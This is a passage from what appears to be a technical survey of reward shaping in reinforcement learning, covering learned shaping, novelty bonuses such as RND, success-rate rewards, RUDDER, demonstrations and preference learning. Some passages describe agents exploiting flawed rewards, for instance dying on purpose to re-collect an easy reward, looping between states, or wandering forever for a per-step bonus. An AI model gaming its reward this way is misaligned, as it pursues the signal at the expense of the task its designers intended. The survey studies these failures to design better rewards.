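In the helpful and harmful tests, one weight for the whole task would have been enough. The researchers tried this with continuous actions, and the agent learned faster and better than with any of the three versions of BiPaRS. Separate weights had an advantage only when the researchers made f helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. BiPaRS did best in that test, and the single weight no longer did as well. A designer who trusts the shape of a reward but not its size should therefore probably start with one weight.

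The MuJoCo test used a shaping reward that conflicted with the task because it favored small joint torques, with an average below 0.25, while fast movement often requires large ones. BiPaRS adapted to the conflict over ten runs on each of five tasks. In Hopper, the two meta-gradient versions first reduced the torque, then increased it again, and ended far ahead of the baselines.

Hand-designed shaping was again a baseline, both added directly and converted by dynamic potential-based advice. The third baseline, RCPO, treats the torque limit as a constraint. All three use the torque term, so beating them shows that adjusting a bad reward is better than following it. Leaving the reward out might work as well or better, since the paper notes that the torque reward made the tasks harder to optimise.

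*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the outer loop more to adjust. Its behaviour alignment reward function is a learned combination of the task reward and a designer's heuristic reward, and the algorithm can change the weight of each. The baselines included hand-designed shaping, both with and without the potential-based form. Potential-based shaping often impaired learning in these tests, as it had on Reacher in the HuRL tests.

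### A second agent that chooses the reward

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* gives the outer loop to its second agent, the Shaper. In its method, ROSA, the Shaper decides in which states to reward the first agent, the Controller. If the Shaper's action at step t is the number cₜ, the Controller receives

F = cₜ − cₜ₋₁/γ

The shaping terms cancel in the discounted sum, as they do for a potential. The term cₜ is added to the return at step t with a factor of γᵗ and subtracted at step t + 1 with the same factor, because γᵗ⁺¹/γ = γᵗ. The paper proves that ROSA therefore leaves the Controller's optimal policy unchanged, a guarantee that LIRPG and BiPaRS give up.

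The Shaper's reward is the Controller's shaped reward, minus a penalty each time the Shaper switches the shaping on, plus a bonus when the Controller visits an unfamiliar state. The penalty discourages the Shaper from shaping everywhere. In the experiments, the Shaper had only one size of reward available, so it only had to decide where to use it.

In the maze with two goals, the Controller often went to the lesser goal at first, but shifted to the better one as the Shaper placed rewards along the path to it. Another maze had a large area with nothing of value, where an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus wasted time. The Shaper learned not to place rewards there.

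The benchmark results were more mixed. ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on sparse Cartpole and the Atari game Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. The competitors were plain PPO, two exploration bonuses, LIRPG and, on Cartpole only, BiPaRS. Hand-designed shaping was used only as an input to BiPaRS, and the paper doesn't report how an agent performs when it receives that shaping directly.

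ROSA also requires people to tune its switching cost. On a 25 × 25 gridworld, it worked well only when this cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1. Below that range, the Shaper added rewards too freely, and above it, the Shaper could leave out useful rewards.

Ma and colleagues' ReLara (2024) has a similar structure without the switches. A reward agent observes the state and the policy agent's action, and outputs a shaping reward. Its own reward is the task reward, so it learns from long-term consequences through ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't need to differentiate through the policy's update. The paper compared ReLara with unshaped learners and other automatic methods, including ROSA, on continuous control tasks with sparse or delayed rewards. Hand-designed shaping wasn't one of the main baselines.

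### Populations and recent bi-level methods

An outer loop can also work without a gradient. Jaderberg and colleagues used a population-based search to tune the internal rewards of agents for winning at capture the flag in the shooter Quake III (*Science*, 2019). *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* names this as perhaps its closest related work. In a population of 30, weaker agents copied the networks and reward settings of stronger ones, with random changes to the settings.

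This outer loop evaluates a reward by the results of many matches rather than by one update, so it can favor a reward whose benefits appear later. The comparison included self-play agents with hand-designed shaping, which ended up weaker than the full system. But the full system also had a different memory architecture, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the learned rewards.

It takes about (1.645 × 0.5/0.05)² ≈ 270 matches to tell with 95% confidence that a reward setting wins 55% of matches rather than 50%. When differences are this small, an agent in the population that copies another after fewer matches will often copy a reward that did well by chance.

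More recent work keeps the two loops but changes what the outer one measures or restricts what it can do. In a *Nature Communications* paper on discovering reward functions for embodied agents, Lu and colleagues have the outer loop minimise regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. For a single task, the best achievable return is constant, so minimising regret is the same as maximising the task return. They focus on replacing rewards that people design or tune by hand, and report faster policy optimisation and better adaptation across tasks.

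*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* instead starts from a hand-designed reward and penalizes the learned reward for moving too far from it. This seems sensible for a walking robot, because it preserves what engineers already know and keeps the reward easier to interpret. It also depends on the original reward being roughly right. BiPaRS had to completely reverse the harmful Cartpole reward, which a strong penalty for departing from the original would have prevented.

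The outer loop may also find a reward that works only in the training environment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by scoring each trained agent in separate validation environments, without the shaping reward. An evolutionary algorithm then proposes new shaping parameters near those that did well. The algorithm needs only one score per agent, so it can work when the details of the validation runs are unavailable. *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a bi-level reward search outside control and games, to reasoning agents.

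### What the task score can't prevent

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* makes the strongest version of the claim that these rewards can't mislead. It states that the Shaper's rewards never reduce the Controller's total task return. The supporting proof guarantees that the shaped agent does at least as well as the unshaped one after some finite number of learning steps, but doesn't specify that number. If an experiment's fixed training budget runs out before then, the shaped agent can still be behind.

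With LIRPG on Ant and the random reward in Cartpole, agents did worse with a shaping reward adjusted for the task score than with no shaping. Neither result contradicts ROSA's proof, which covers a different method, but both contradict the general claim that adjusting a shaping reward for the task score prevents it from doing harm. The task score can show that a shaping reward is harmful, but the outer loop still has to detect the harm, attribute it to the right part of the reward and correct it before training ends.

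It can't begin to do this until the agent has received some task reward. In LIRPG, the gradient contains the factor G_task, which is zero in the corridor until the agent first reaches cell 10. Until then, the shaping reward keeps its random initial values, apart from changes caused by errors in the value estimates. These values could lead the agent in either direction. This stage can be very long in a task like the corridor with resets, where one mistake undoes all progress.

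Most of the published tests do not have truly sparse rewards. Delayed MuJoCo gives a reward at least every 20 steps, and Sparse Cartpole gives −1 whenever the pole falls, which happens in almost every episode with an untrained agent. ROSA is better prepared for truly sparse tasks because its Shaper also receives a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus depends on the agent's experience rather than the task score, so the Shaper is not optimised for the score alone. In the gridworld test, ROSA without the bonus still beat plain PPO, though it did better with a strong bonus.

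Even when rewards are frequent, a gradient that accounts only for the next update can point in the wrong direction. For example, an agent might reach a fork where going left always earns 0.5, while going right leads to a difficult path with a reward of 1 at the end. If the agent currently completes that path one time in ten, going right earns 0.1 on average, but it would earn almost 1 after practice. LIRPG's gradient reflects only the current loss of 0.4, so it lowers the bonus for going right, and the agent then practises the difficult path even less. A human designer who knew about the reward at the end would raise the bonus.

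Accounting for the effects of shaping over more policy updates takes a lot of computing resources. The incremental version of BiPaRS tracks how each parameter of the weight network has affected each parameter of the policy network. If the two networks had 5,000 parameters each, the full record would contain 25 million numbers. The record also covers only past updates, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would learn from further practice. In the Cartpole and Hopper tests, the incremental version did about as well as the version that differentiates through one update, so there is little evidence so far that the longer record is worth the extra resources.

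The gradient is also noisy because it comes from the same few episodes that train the policy. In the example with two actions, the exact gradient for the good action's bonus was about 0.06. An estimate from a single try is 0.235 if the agent chooses the good action and 0 if it chooses the bad one. The average is about 0.12, twice the correct value, because LIRPG uses the same try for both factors of the gradient. Larger batches reduce the error, and the Atari agents used 80 steps per update. But task returns vary far more in a real game than in this example, and an early error in the shaping reward affects which experience the agent collects next.

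Changing the reward faster would correct errors sooner but also give the policy a less stable target. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how the speed of adaptation relates to the stability of the learner.

LIRPG's outer loop needs additional networks but no extra environment steps within a run, since it reuses the episodes that train the policy. Finding its settings can take many more steps. If the researchers ran all 24 combinations five times on each Atari game, the search took 6 billion steps per game, compared with 250 million for plain A2C. A designer could test many hand-written rewards in that many steps. All 30 capture-the-flag agents learn the task during the search for a reward, so the same steps serve both purposes.

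Zhang, Hong and colleagues try to reduce the training required with ORSO, a method that decides during training which candidate shaping reward to continue with. Training an agent for a million steps on each of eight candidates would take eight million steps, even if half of them were clearly failing after the first 100,000. They prove a bound on how much reward ORSO loses by not knowing the best candidate in advance. Such a method still has to avoid dropping a candidate because the agent improves slowly at first, which is the same difficulty as at the fork.

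## Bonuses computed from the agent's own experience

Methods that adjust a shaping reward to raise the task score can't improve that reward until the agent has scored. A bonus computed from the agent's own experience can work from the first step, since it needs only a record of what the agent has seen. The most common type rewards novelty. After the first successes, the same record can also be used to reward states that often precede success, or to move a late reward back to the steps that led to it. These methods don't require outside knowledge of the task, although people still choose the size of the bonus.

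### Two ways to measure novelty

The simplest novelty bonus depends on visit counts. In the corridor, the agent might earn 1/√n on its nth visit to a cell, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting fails on raw pixels because the same screen rarely appears twice. Pseudo-counts, introduced in 2016, replace the tally with a density model, which estimates how likely each screen is. If the model gives the current screen a probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

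N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If cell 5 makes up 2 of the agent's first 10 observations, its estimated probability is ρ = 2/10, which rises to ρ′ = 3/11 after one more observation of the cell. These values give a pseudo-count of N = 2, the true count. When the observations are screen images, training on one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a slightly altered room counts as partly familiar.

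Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent when a model fails to predict what happens next. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this on 14 Atari games and found that the agent learned faster than with plain random exploration. But on Q*bert the bonus lowered the score. The game changed too abruptly for the model to adapt, so the bonus was about the same in nearly every state.

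Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the model has to predict. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. It creates a target network with random weights and never changes them.
2. The target network turns each observation into a list of numbers.
3. A predictor network trains to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has visited.
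4. The agent's bonus is the predictor's squared error.

The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn, so that its error is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits, training a predictor mostly on zeros plus some examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

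RND also counts future bonuses past the end of an episode, but not future game points. The agent can still find new rooms in the next episode, and if bonuses stopped counting when it died, it might avoid any risky jump. If points carried over, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The value network therefore has separate outputs for points and bonuses.

### Results on six hard games

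Burda and colleagues trained PPO for 1.97 billion frames on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They compared RND with PPO alone and with PPO plus a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation.

| Game | PPO alone | Next-observation bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
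| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the RND bonus alone found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. The game suits a novelty bonus because collecting keys and opening doors leads to new rooms and also earns points.

The exact scores are uncertain. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their best settings with ten seeds instead of five, they got a very different result. They attribute this partly to the agent's early choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, and partly to possible differences between versions of their code.

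RND also rarely finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and opening a door uses up a key. To reach the last room, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. The novelty bonus for saving the keys is too small and too delayed to make up for those points.

### The noisy-television problem

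Prediction error can stay high because the agent has seen too little or because the outcome is random, and only the first is a reason to explore. In the standard thought experiment, an agent with a prediction-error bonus finds a television showing static and never leaves, because it can't predict the next picture.

Suppose cell 0 of the corridor has a one-pixel screen that turns black (0) or white (1) at random on each step. The best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. With this error as the bonus, a bonus weight of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, staying in cell 0 forever is worth 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5, while walking to the goal returns 0.91. More experience doesn't reduce the error, since 0.5 is already the best prediction.

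This problem caused the low score of 400 in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because the game sometimes repeated the previous action, the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. PPO with no bonus scored 2,497.

RND avoids this problem because its target never changes. The one-pixel screen can show only two pictures, and the predictor can learn the target's output for both, so the bonus disappears. A large screen full of static may never show the same picture twice. The bonus then disappears only if the predictor generalises from static it has seen to new static, which the design doesn't guarantee.

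The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) addresses the problem by ignoring what the agent can't influence. It trains one network to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, then measures prediction errors only in the features that this network uses. These features leave out static, but a television that switches to a random channel when the agent presses a button might still attract the agent, because the picture shows which action it took.

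Other methods reward improvement in the predictions instead of the error. The agent then has no lasting reward for watching the television, but Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need a lot of computation. Avoiding noise also doesn't guarantee good exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs one simple environment in which particular versions of bonuses for rare states, prediction errors, control over the environment and information gain can all lead to inferior exploration. For each bonus, at least one policy that maximises it gathers less useful information than another policy could. Information is useful in this sense if it can stand in for the experience of behaving differently.

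### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Researchers often tuned exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and took success there as progress on exploration in general. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on 60 Atari games. They added RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Every agent trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability.

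On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored about 5,000 points, no better than the two older pseudo-count methods, and all three scored far above ε-greedy. The bonuses made no visible difference on five of the six other games with sparse rewards, and on the sixth, Gravitar, ε-greedy did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by roughly as much on others.

After 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, the bonuses had some large effects on scores, both positive and negative. CTS is one of the two pseudo-count methods.

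| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 16,167 | 31,271 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 |

RND raised PPO's score on Venture from 0 to 1,859, but Rainbow reached 1,460 with no bonus and far fewer frames. Much of RND's apparent gain on Venture may therefore reflect a weakness of PPO. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's prioritised replay provides some of the same benefit as a bonus, because it trains more often on rare but important transitions.

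One possible explanation for the bonuses' poor results was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much in other games. Retuning CTS and RND on five easier games raised scores on those five, but not on other easy games. Another possible explanation was that 200 million frames of training were too few. With a billion frames, no method improved on the hard games except RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

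However, the study tested the RND bonus without the separate value outputs and other techniques from the original paper. An earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that those techniques had been critical to RND's score. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that the bonus alone brings general gains, but the full system might still do better.

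The workshop version also concluded that bonuses typically hurt performance on easy games. The results for all 60 games are more mixed, and RND and ICM matched ε-greedy on the easy games of the original Atari training set. Noisy Networks, which add learned random noise to the agent's network without changing the reward, gave the most consistent improvement across all the games.

Evidence from outside Atari is harder to combine. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several earlier reviews sorted bonuses into categories without testing them in a common framework, and that some experimental comparisons left out bonuses for learning skills. In Crafter, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) trained 13 agents per reward for a million steps each. Agents with a task reward tailored to the game beat agents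 with only an entropy or information-gain bonus on most of five measures of exploration, so a good task reward can produce more exploration than a bonus designed to encourage it. The experiment doesn't show what a bonus would add to the task reward, because the agents given a bonus trained on it alone.

### Bonuses that last too long or fade too soon

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent novelty bonus can bias the final policy, and recommends one that fades to zero as the agent learns about its environment.

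A count bonus with ten times the weight can distort the agent's decisions for a hundred times as many visits. At γ = 0.99, a wasted step in cell 0 of the corridor reduces the agent's return by about 0.009. A bonus of 0.1/√n falls below that after about 120 visits, but a bonus of 1/√n takes about 12,000.

Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept putting itself in danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull in Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that the bonus for such moments lingered because they are hard to reach, and so stayed rare and novel in the agent's experience.

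A bonus can also fade before the agent finds the goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor with resets has often reached cell 7 but never cell 10. Once the bonuses for the familiar cells have faded, the agent has no incentive to return to cell 7, where the unexplored part begins. Ali Taïga and colleagues describe a similar failure in their longest runs, where agents stopped making progress and their bonuses shrank. By then, the agents were taking few random actions that could have helped them escape.

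### Bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged

A better schedule reduces these problems, but a stricter fix is to subtract each bonus from a later reward. ROSA does this one step later. In general, a bonus b is offset k steps later by subtracting b/γᵏ. The discounted terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the optimal policy stays the same if every subtraction happens before the episode ends.

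Forbes and colleagues developed potential-based intrinsic motivation (2024) to correct novelty bonuses that keep changing and depend on the agent's history. The method subtracts the whole accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. Their extension, generalised reward matching, can subtract bonuses at other steps after the agent receives them. They proved that both methods leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. In Cliff Walking and MiniGrid's DoorKey, the corrections stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

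Long episodes make it difficult to offset a bonus with a later penalty. With γ = 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 0.1 takes a penalty of about 0.27 after 100 steps but more than 2,300 after 1,000 steps. A penalty that large is harmless in theory, but it would overwhelm any ordinary task reward in a learner's estimates. Offsetting the bonus immediately keeps the penalty small, but the encouragement then barely lasts.

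In 2025 Forbes and colleagues concluded that these corrections were effectively unsuitable for complex games with long episodes. Their replacement, ADOPS, drops the requirement that every behaviour earn the same total bonus. Bonuses may favour some actions over others as long as the task's optimal policies stay optimal. If going right is worth 1 and going left 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 for going left still leaves right as the better choice, and only a bonus above 0.5 would need correction. They proved that ADOPS allows rewards that no potential can express. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents used novelty bonuses more effectively with ADOPS than with the earlier corrections. In practice, though, an agent has to estimate which actions are best for the task, and it has little basis for doing so before its first success.

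In the Bayes-adaptive account of Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), a state includes both the agent's position and everything it has learned so far, and the state's value combines the value of that information with the value of the position. A bonus helps when it rises with this combined value. The noisy television misleads the agent because its pictures are surprising but give it no useful information.

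They then define a potential over the enlarged state. In the corridor, it could be 0.1 times the number of different cells the agent has visited. Reaching a new cell raises the potential, but it can never exceed 1.1, and once the agent has seen every cell, the shaping reward is the same for all of them. Endless static can't keep generating reward under such a scheme, because a potential that never falls and has an upper limit allows only a limited total gain.

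They proved that in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks to become a better learner, any potential of this kind preserves the optimal way of learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they proved that the agent doesn't end up pursuing the bonus at the task's expense, provided the potential is also bounded and never decreases. Neither guarantee covers how quickly the agent will find a reward. They demonstrated the approach on simple betting problems (Bernoulli bandits) and Mountain Car, which are far easier than the Atari games.

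### Rewarding states that precede success

A novelty bonus is the same for a dead end and the last step before the goal if the agent has seen them equally often. In *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024) distinguish such states by how often each occurred in successful attempts (N_S) and in failed ones (N_F). Their method, SASR, bases the shaping reward on the success rate, N_S / (N_S + N_F).

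Suppose the agent makes 20 attempts at the corridor within a time limit, and 4 of them reach the goal. All 20 pass through cell 0, 8 reach cell 5 and 5 reach cell 9. If each cell is counted once per attempt, the success rates for these cells are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The rates rise towards the goal even though the algorithm isn't given the goal's location.

With so little data these rates are unreliable. SASR therefore draws each reward at random from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is:

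reward ~ Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1)

For a state with no record, SASR draws a success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. After four failures and no success, the average falls to 1/6, so unvisited states get a higher bonus on average than states where the agent has only failed. Before the first success, SASR therefore acts as a kind of novelty bonus. As the record grows, the drawn rates settle close to the observed success rate.

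Continuous states never repeat exactly, so SASR estimates the counts from nearby stored states, giving closer ones more weight. It recomputes the reward whenever the agent reuses a stored transition, which keeps outdated rewards out of the replay buffer.

The reward isn't potential-based, so in principle an agent could earn more by looping between cells 8 and 9 than by finishing. But if the episode then runs out of time, it counts as a failure and lowers the success rates of both cells. This can weaken the incentive to loop, though Ma and colleagues don't prove that it always does.

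They trained SAC with SASR on 14 sparse-reward tasks, with ten runs each, and compared it with ten other methods. SASR had the highest final score on ten tasks, shared it on two, and came second on two. The following scores are typical:

| Task | SASR | ReLara | RND | SAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntStand | 94.9 | 90.5 | 4.0 | 31.6 |
| RobotReach | 170.2 | 187.9 | 69.3 | 156.5 |
| RobotPush | 167.1 | 166.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
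| RobotSlide | 132.3 | 111.6 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6,738 | 2,422 | 5,494 | 0 |

Some of these wins are tiny, such as 167.1 against 166.9 on RobotPush. The standard errors don't show whether these wins would repeat in new training runs, because they only measure variation across 100 test episodes of the final models. The advantage over unshaped SAC is much clearer on most tasks, but not on RobotReach, where unshaped SAC beat six of the seven competing shaping methods.

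On AntStand, where a four-legged robot has to raise its body, SASR learned rewards that rose roughly with the robot's height. A designer could have written that reward in one line, but none of the ten methods compared with SASR used hand-designed shaping. The experiment therefore shows that SASR can discover a sensible reward, but not that this takes less effort or works better than writing one.

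SASR also needs some tuning. It did best with a weight between 0.4 and 0.8, and less well at 0.2 and at 1. Keeping every state in the record made the estimates too confident too early, while keeping only 1% slowed learning. Replacing the random draws with the plain success rate also hurt performance, which suggests that the early randomness helps exploration.

### Moving a delayed reward to the steps that earned it

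SASR adds reward for promising states. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps the total reward of each episode the same and changes when the agent receives it. After each step, an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, predicts the episode's final return. The reward for each step is the change in this prediction. A correction at the end makes up the difference between the last prediction and the actual return.

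Suppose an agent has to find a key and open a door, and it receives a reward of 1 only when it leaves the building some time later:

| Event | Predicted return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the building | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Picks up the key | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wanders around | 0.6 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Leaves, with a return of 1 | – | 0.1 (correction) |

The rewards still add up to 1, but the agent learns immediately that the key mattered and the wandering didn't. If it had lost the key and failed, the prediction might have dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. That step would then earn a reward of −0.5, and a final correction of −0.1 would bring the total to 0.

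Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that such a redistribution preserves the optimal policies even when the predictions are poor. The proof assumes γ = 1. With discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step increases its value, so the totals would no longer match.

Potential-based shaping with γ = 1 would give the same rewards as those in the table, apart from the amount at the start, if the potential were the predicted return and fell to zero at the end. But an ordinary potential depends only on the current state, while the LSTM can remember that the agent picked up the key earlier. In a gridworld where only the first two of 20 moves affected the return, RUDDER learned far faster than potential-based shaping. The researchers designed this and two other artificial tasks to expose weaknesses in the competing methods, so the results are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting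 its usual benefit.

On 52 Atari games, with three seeds each, RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and more slowly on 20. Its final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to RUDDER would occur about one time in sixteen for speed and one in four for final scores, so the overall evidence is weak. The gains were largest on games with long delays. In Bowling, for example, the points arrive after the ball has rolled, and RUDDER moved them back to the actions that steered it. The researchers selected four such games for a closer comparison.

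The RUDDER paper acknowledges that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because its LSTM takes time to train. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences, and its errors can create misleading rewards. The Atari experiments limited redistribution to stretches of 500 frames, so RUDDER couldn't link a reward to an action much further back.

Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that IRCR spreads the return evenly over the episode, while RRD learns a reward for each step by fitting random samples of these rewards to the total return. In the corridor, an even split gives each step 0.1 after a ten-step success and 0.02 after a fifty-step one, so steps on direct routes receive more on average. But if the agent has never reached the goal, every return is zero, and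 there is nothing for RUDDER or its successors to redistribute.

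## Rewards learned from demonstrations, preferences and images

SASR and RUDDER can't identify promising states until the agent has had some success. Demonstrations, human comparisons and pretrained models can guide the agent earlier because they add knowledge from outside its own experience. Many methods that use these sources rely on reward replacement, which leaves no task reward to correct errors in the learned one.

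### Demonstrations as potentials

Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, turned recordings of someone doing the task into a potential. The potential of action a in state s depends on the nearest recorded state s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−½ × distance(s, s_d)²)

Suppose a recording of the corridor shows someone stepping right in cells 0 to 5 and then stops. Stepping right has a potential of 1 in those cells, 0.14 in cell 7 and 0.0003 in cell 9, so the guidance fades outside the recorded region. Stepping left has a potential of 0 everywhere. The potential must depend on the action as well as the state, because a potential based on the state alone would be 1 in all six recorded cells and wouldn't distinguish right from left.

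As with dynamic potential-based advice, the agent has to add this potential back when it chooses an action. In effect, it starts with a value estimate of 1 for the demonstrator's actions and 0 for all other actions. In Cartpole and a Mario game, agents with this shaping learned faster than agents without it.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between camera images, since a small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, a method that uses tracked points instead. It marks the gripper, the object and the target in a reference image, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and expresses their positions relative to the object. A language model then writes a short program that turns these positions into a potential, and a numerical search tunes its constants.

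FLORA needs only five demonstrations, three for tuning and two for validation. It favors programs that identify the current stage of the task and give a potential that rises over each demonstration, with few negative shaping rewards.

Xu and colleagues also modified potential-based shaping. A robot that lifts a peg and drops it at the last moment ends in a state of low potential, so its total shaping reward is almost the same as if it had never touched the peg. FLORA therefore gives an extra bonus when the potential first passes each of several thresholds, and keeps counting that bonus even if the potential falls again. Xu and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policy by treating the highest threshold reached as part of the state.

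The proof assumes a discounted task that never ends. When an episode ends, Grześ's rule sets every terminal potential to zero, which cancels the earlier bonuses at the last step. A robot that had collected four bonuses of 0.1 would lose about 0.4. In such tasks, the agent can't have both the guarantee and lasting credit for partial progress. The robot still receives each bonus when it makes progress, which may be enough to help it learn. In the paper's tests on two difficult tasks, training was stable only with the thresholds.

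On four simple Meta-World tasks, agents shaped by FLORA reached a success rate of 96% within 100,000 steps. On four difficult ones they reached 42% within 200,000 steps, nearly double the best competing method. The strongest competitor was usually ReWiND, a reward model from 2025 that learns from successful videos and from the same videos partly rewound, which imitate failures. Xu and colleagues then trained a real robot arm and tested it 20 times per task:

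| Task and training time | Success signal alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

None of these agents trained on a hand-designed dense reward. The paper uses Meta-World's own dense reward only as the standard for judging how well each learned reward ranks good and bad attempts. On the real robot, a classifier provided the success signal, so policy invariance preserves which policies are optimal under the classifier's labels, and those labels may differ from real success.

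### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to put a number on one. Preference learning trains a network r to explain such comparisons. If R(A) is the sum of the network's rewards over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B, the usual model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the network gives a reward of 0.5 for a step right in the corridor and 0.1 for a step left. Clip A shows three steps right, totaling 1.5, and clip B shows two steps right and one left, totaling 1.1. The model predicts that the person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 60%. Training widens the gap between the two totals if the person chooses A (loss −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51) and narrows it if they choose B (loss −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.91).

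The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predictions if the clips are equally long, but it can change the best policy. If the learned reward is 1 at the goal plus 0.05 on every step, finishing from cell 9 earns 1.05, while walking around forever earns 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Comparisons between equal-length clips can't reveal this error, so the designer has to set the constant another way or keep the agent from influencing the episode's length.

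In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a reward learned from human comparisons instead of the built-in reward. People compared clips of one or two seconds while the agent was learning. The researchers also replaced early endings in the MuJoCo tasks with penalties that the agent had to learn about.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons computed from the built-in reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the reward itself, and with 1,400 comparisons they did slightly better than those agents. Human comparisons were usually somewhat less efficient than computed ones, but they worked better on Ant. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, although the built-in reward already had a bonus for this.

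Results varied more across the seven Atari games. The learned reward had its clearest advantage on the racing game Enduro, where an agent trained with 5,500 human comparisons did better than one trained on the score. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so the score provided little guidance, but people preferred clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, which the score didn't reward. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on comparisons computed from the score never matched those trained directly on the score.

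Some comparisons have no clear answer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives the example of one robot that has lost its grip on a door handle but opened the door further, and another that holds the handle firmly but has opened the door less. Labels for such pairs depend on which requirement the person puts first, and the network can only learn an average of the two views.

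### Similarity scores and AI preferences

A pretrained model can replace the person. The simplest method uses CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and caption match. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the current image and a description of the goal.

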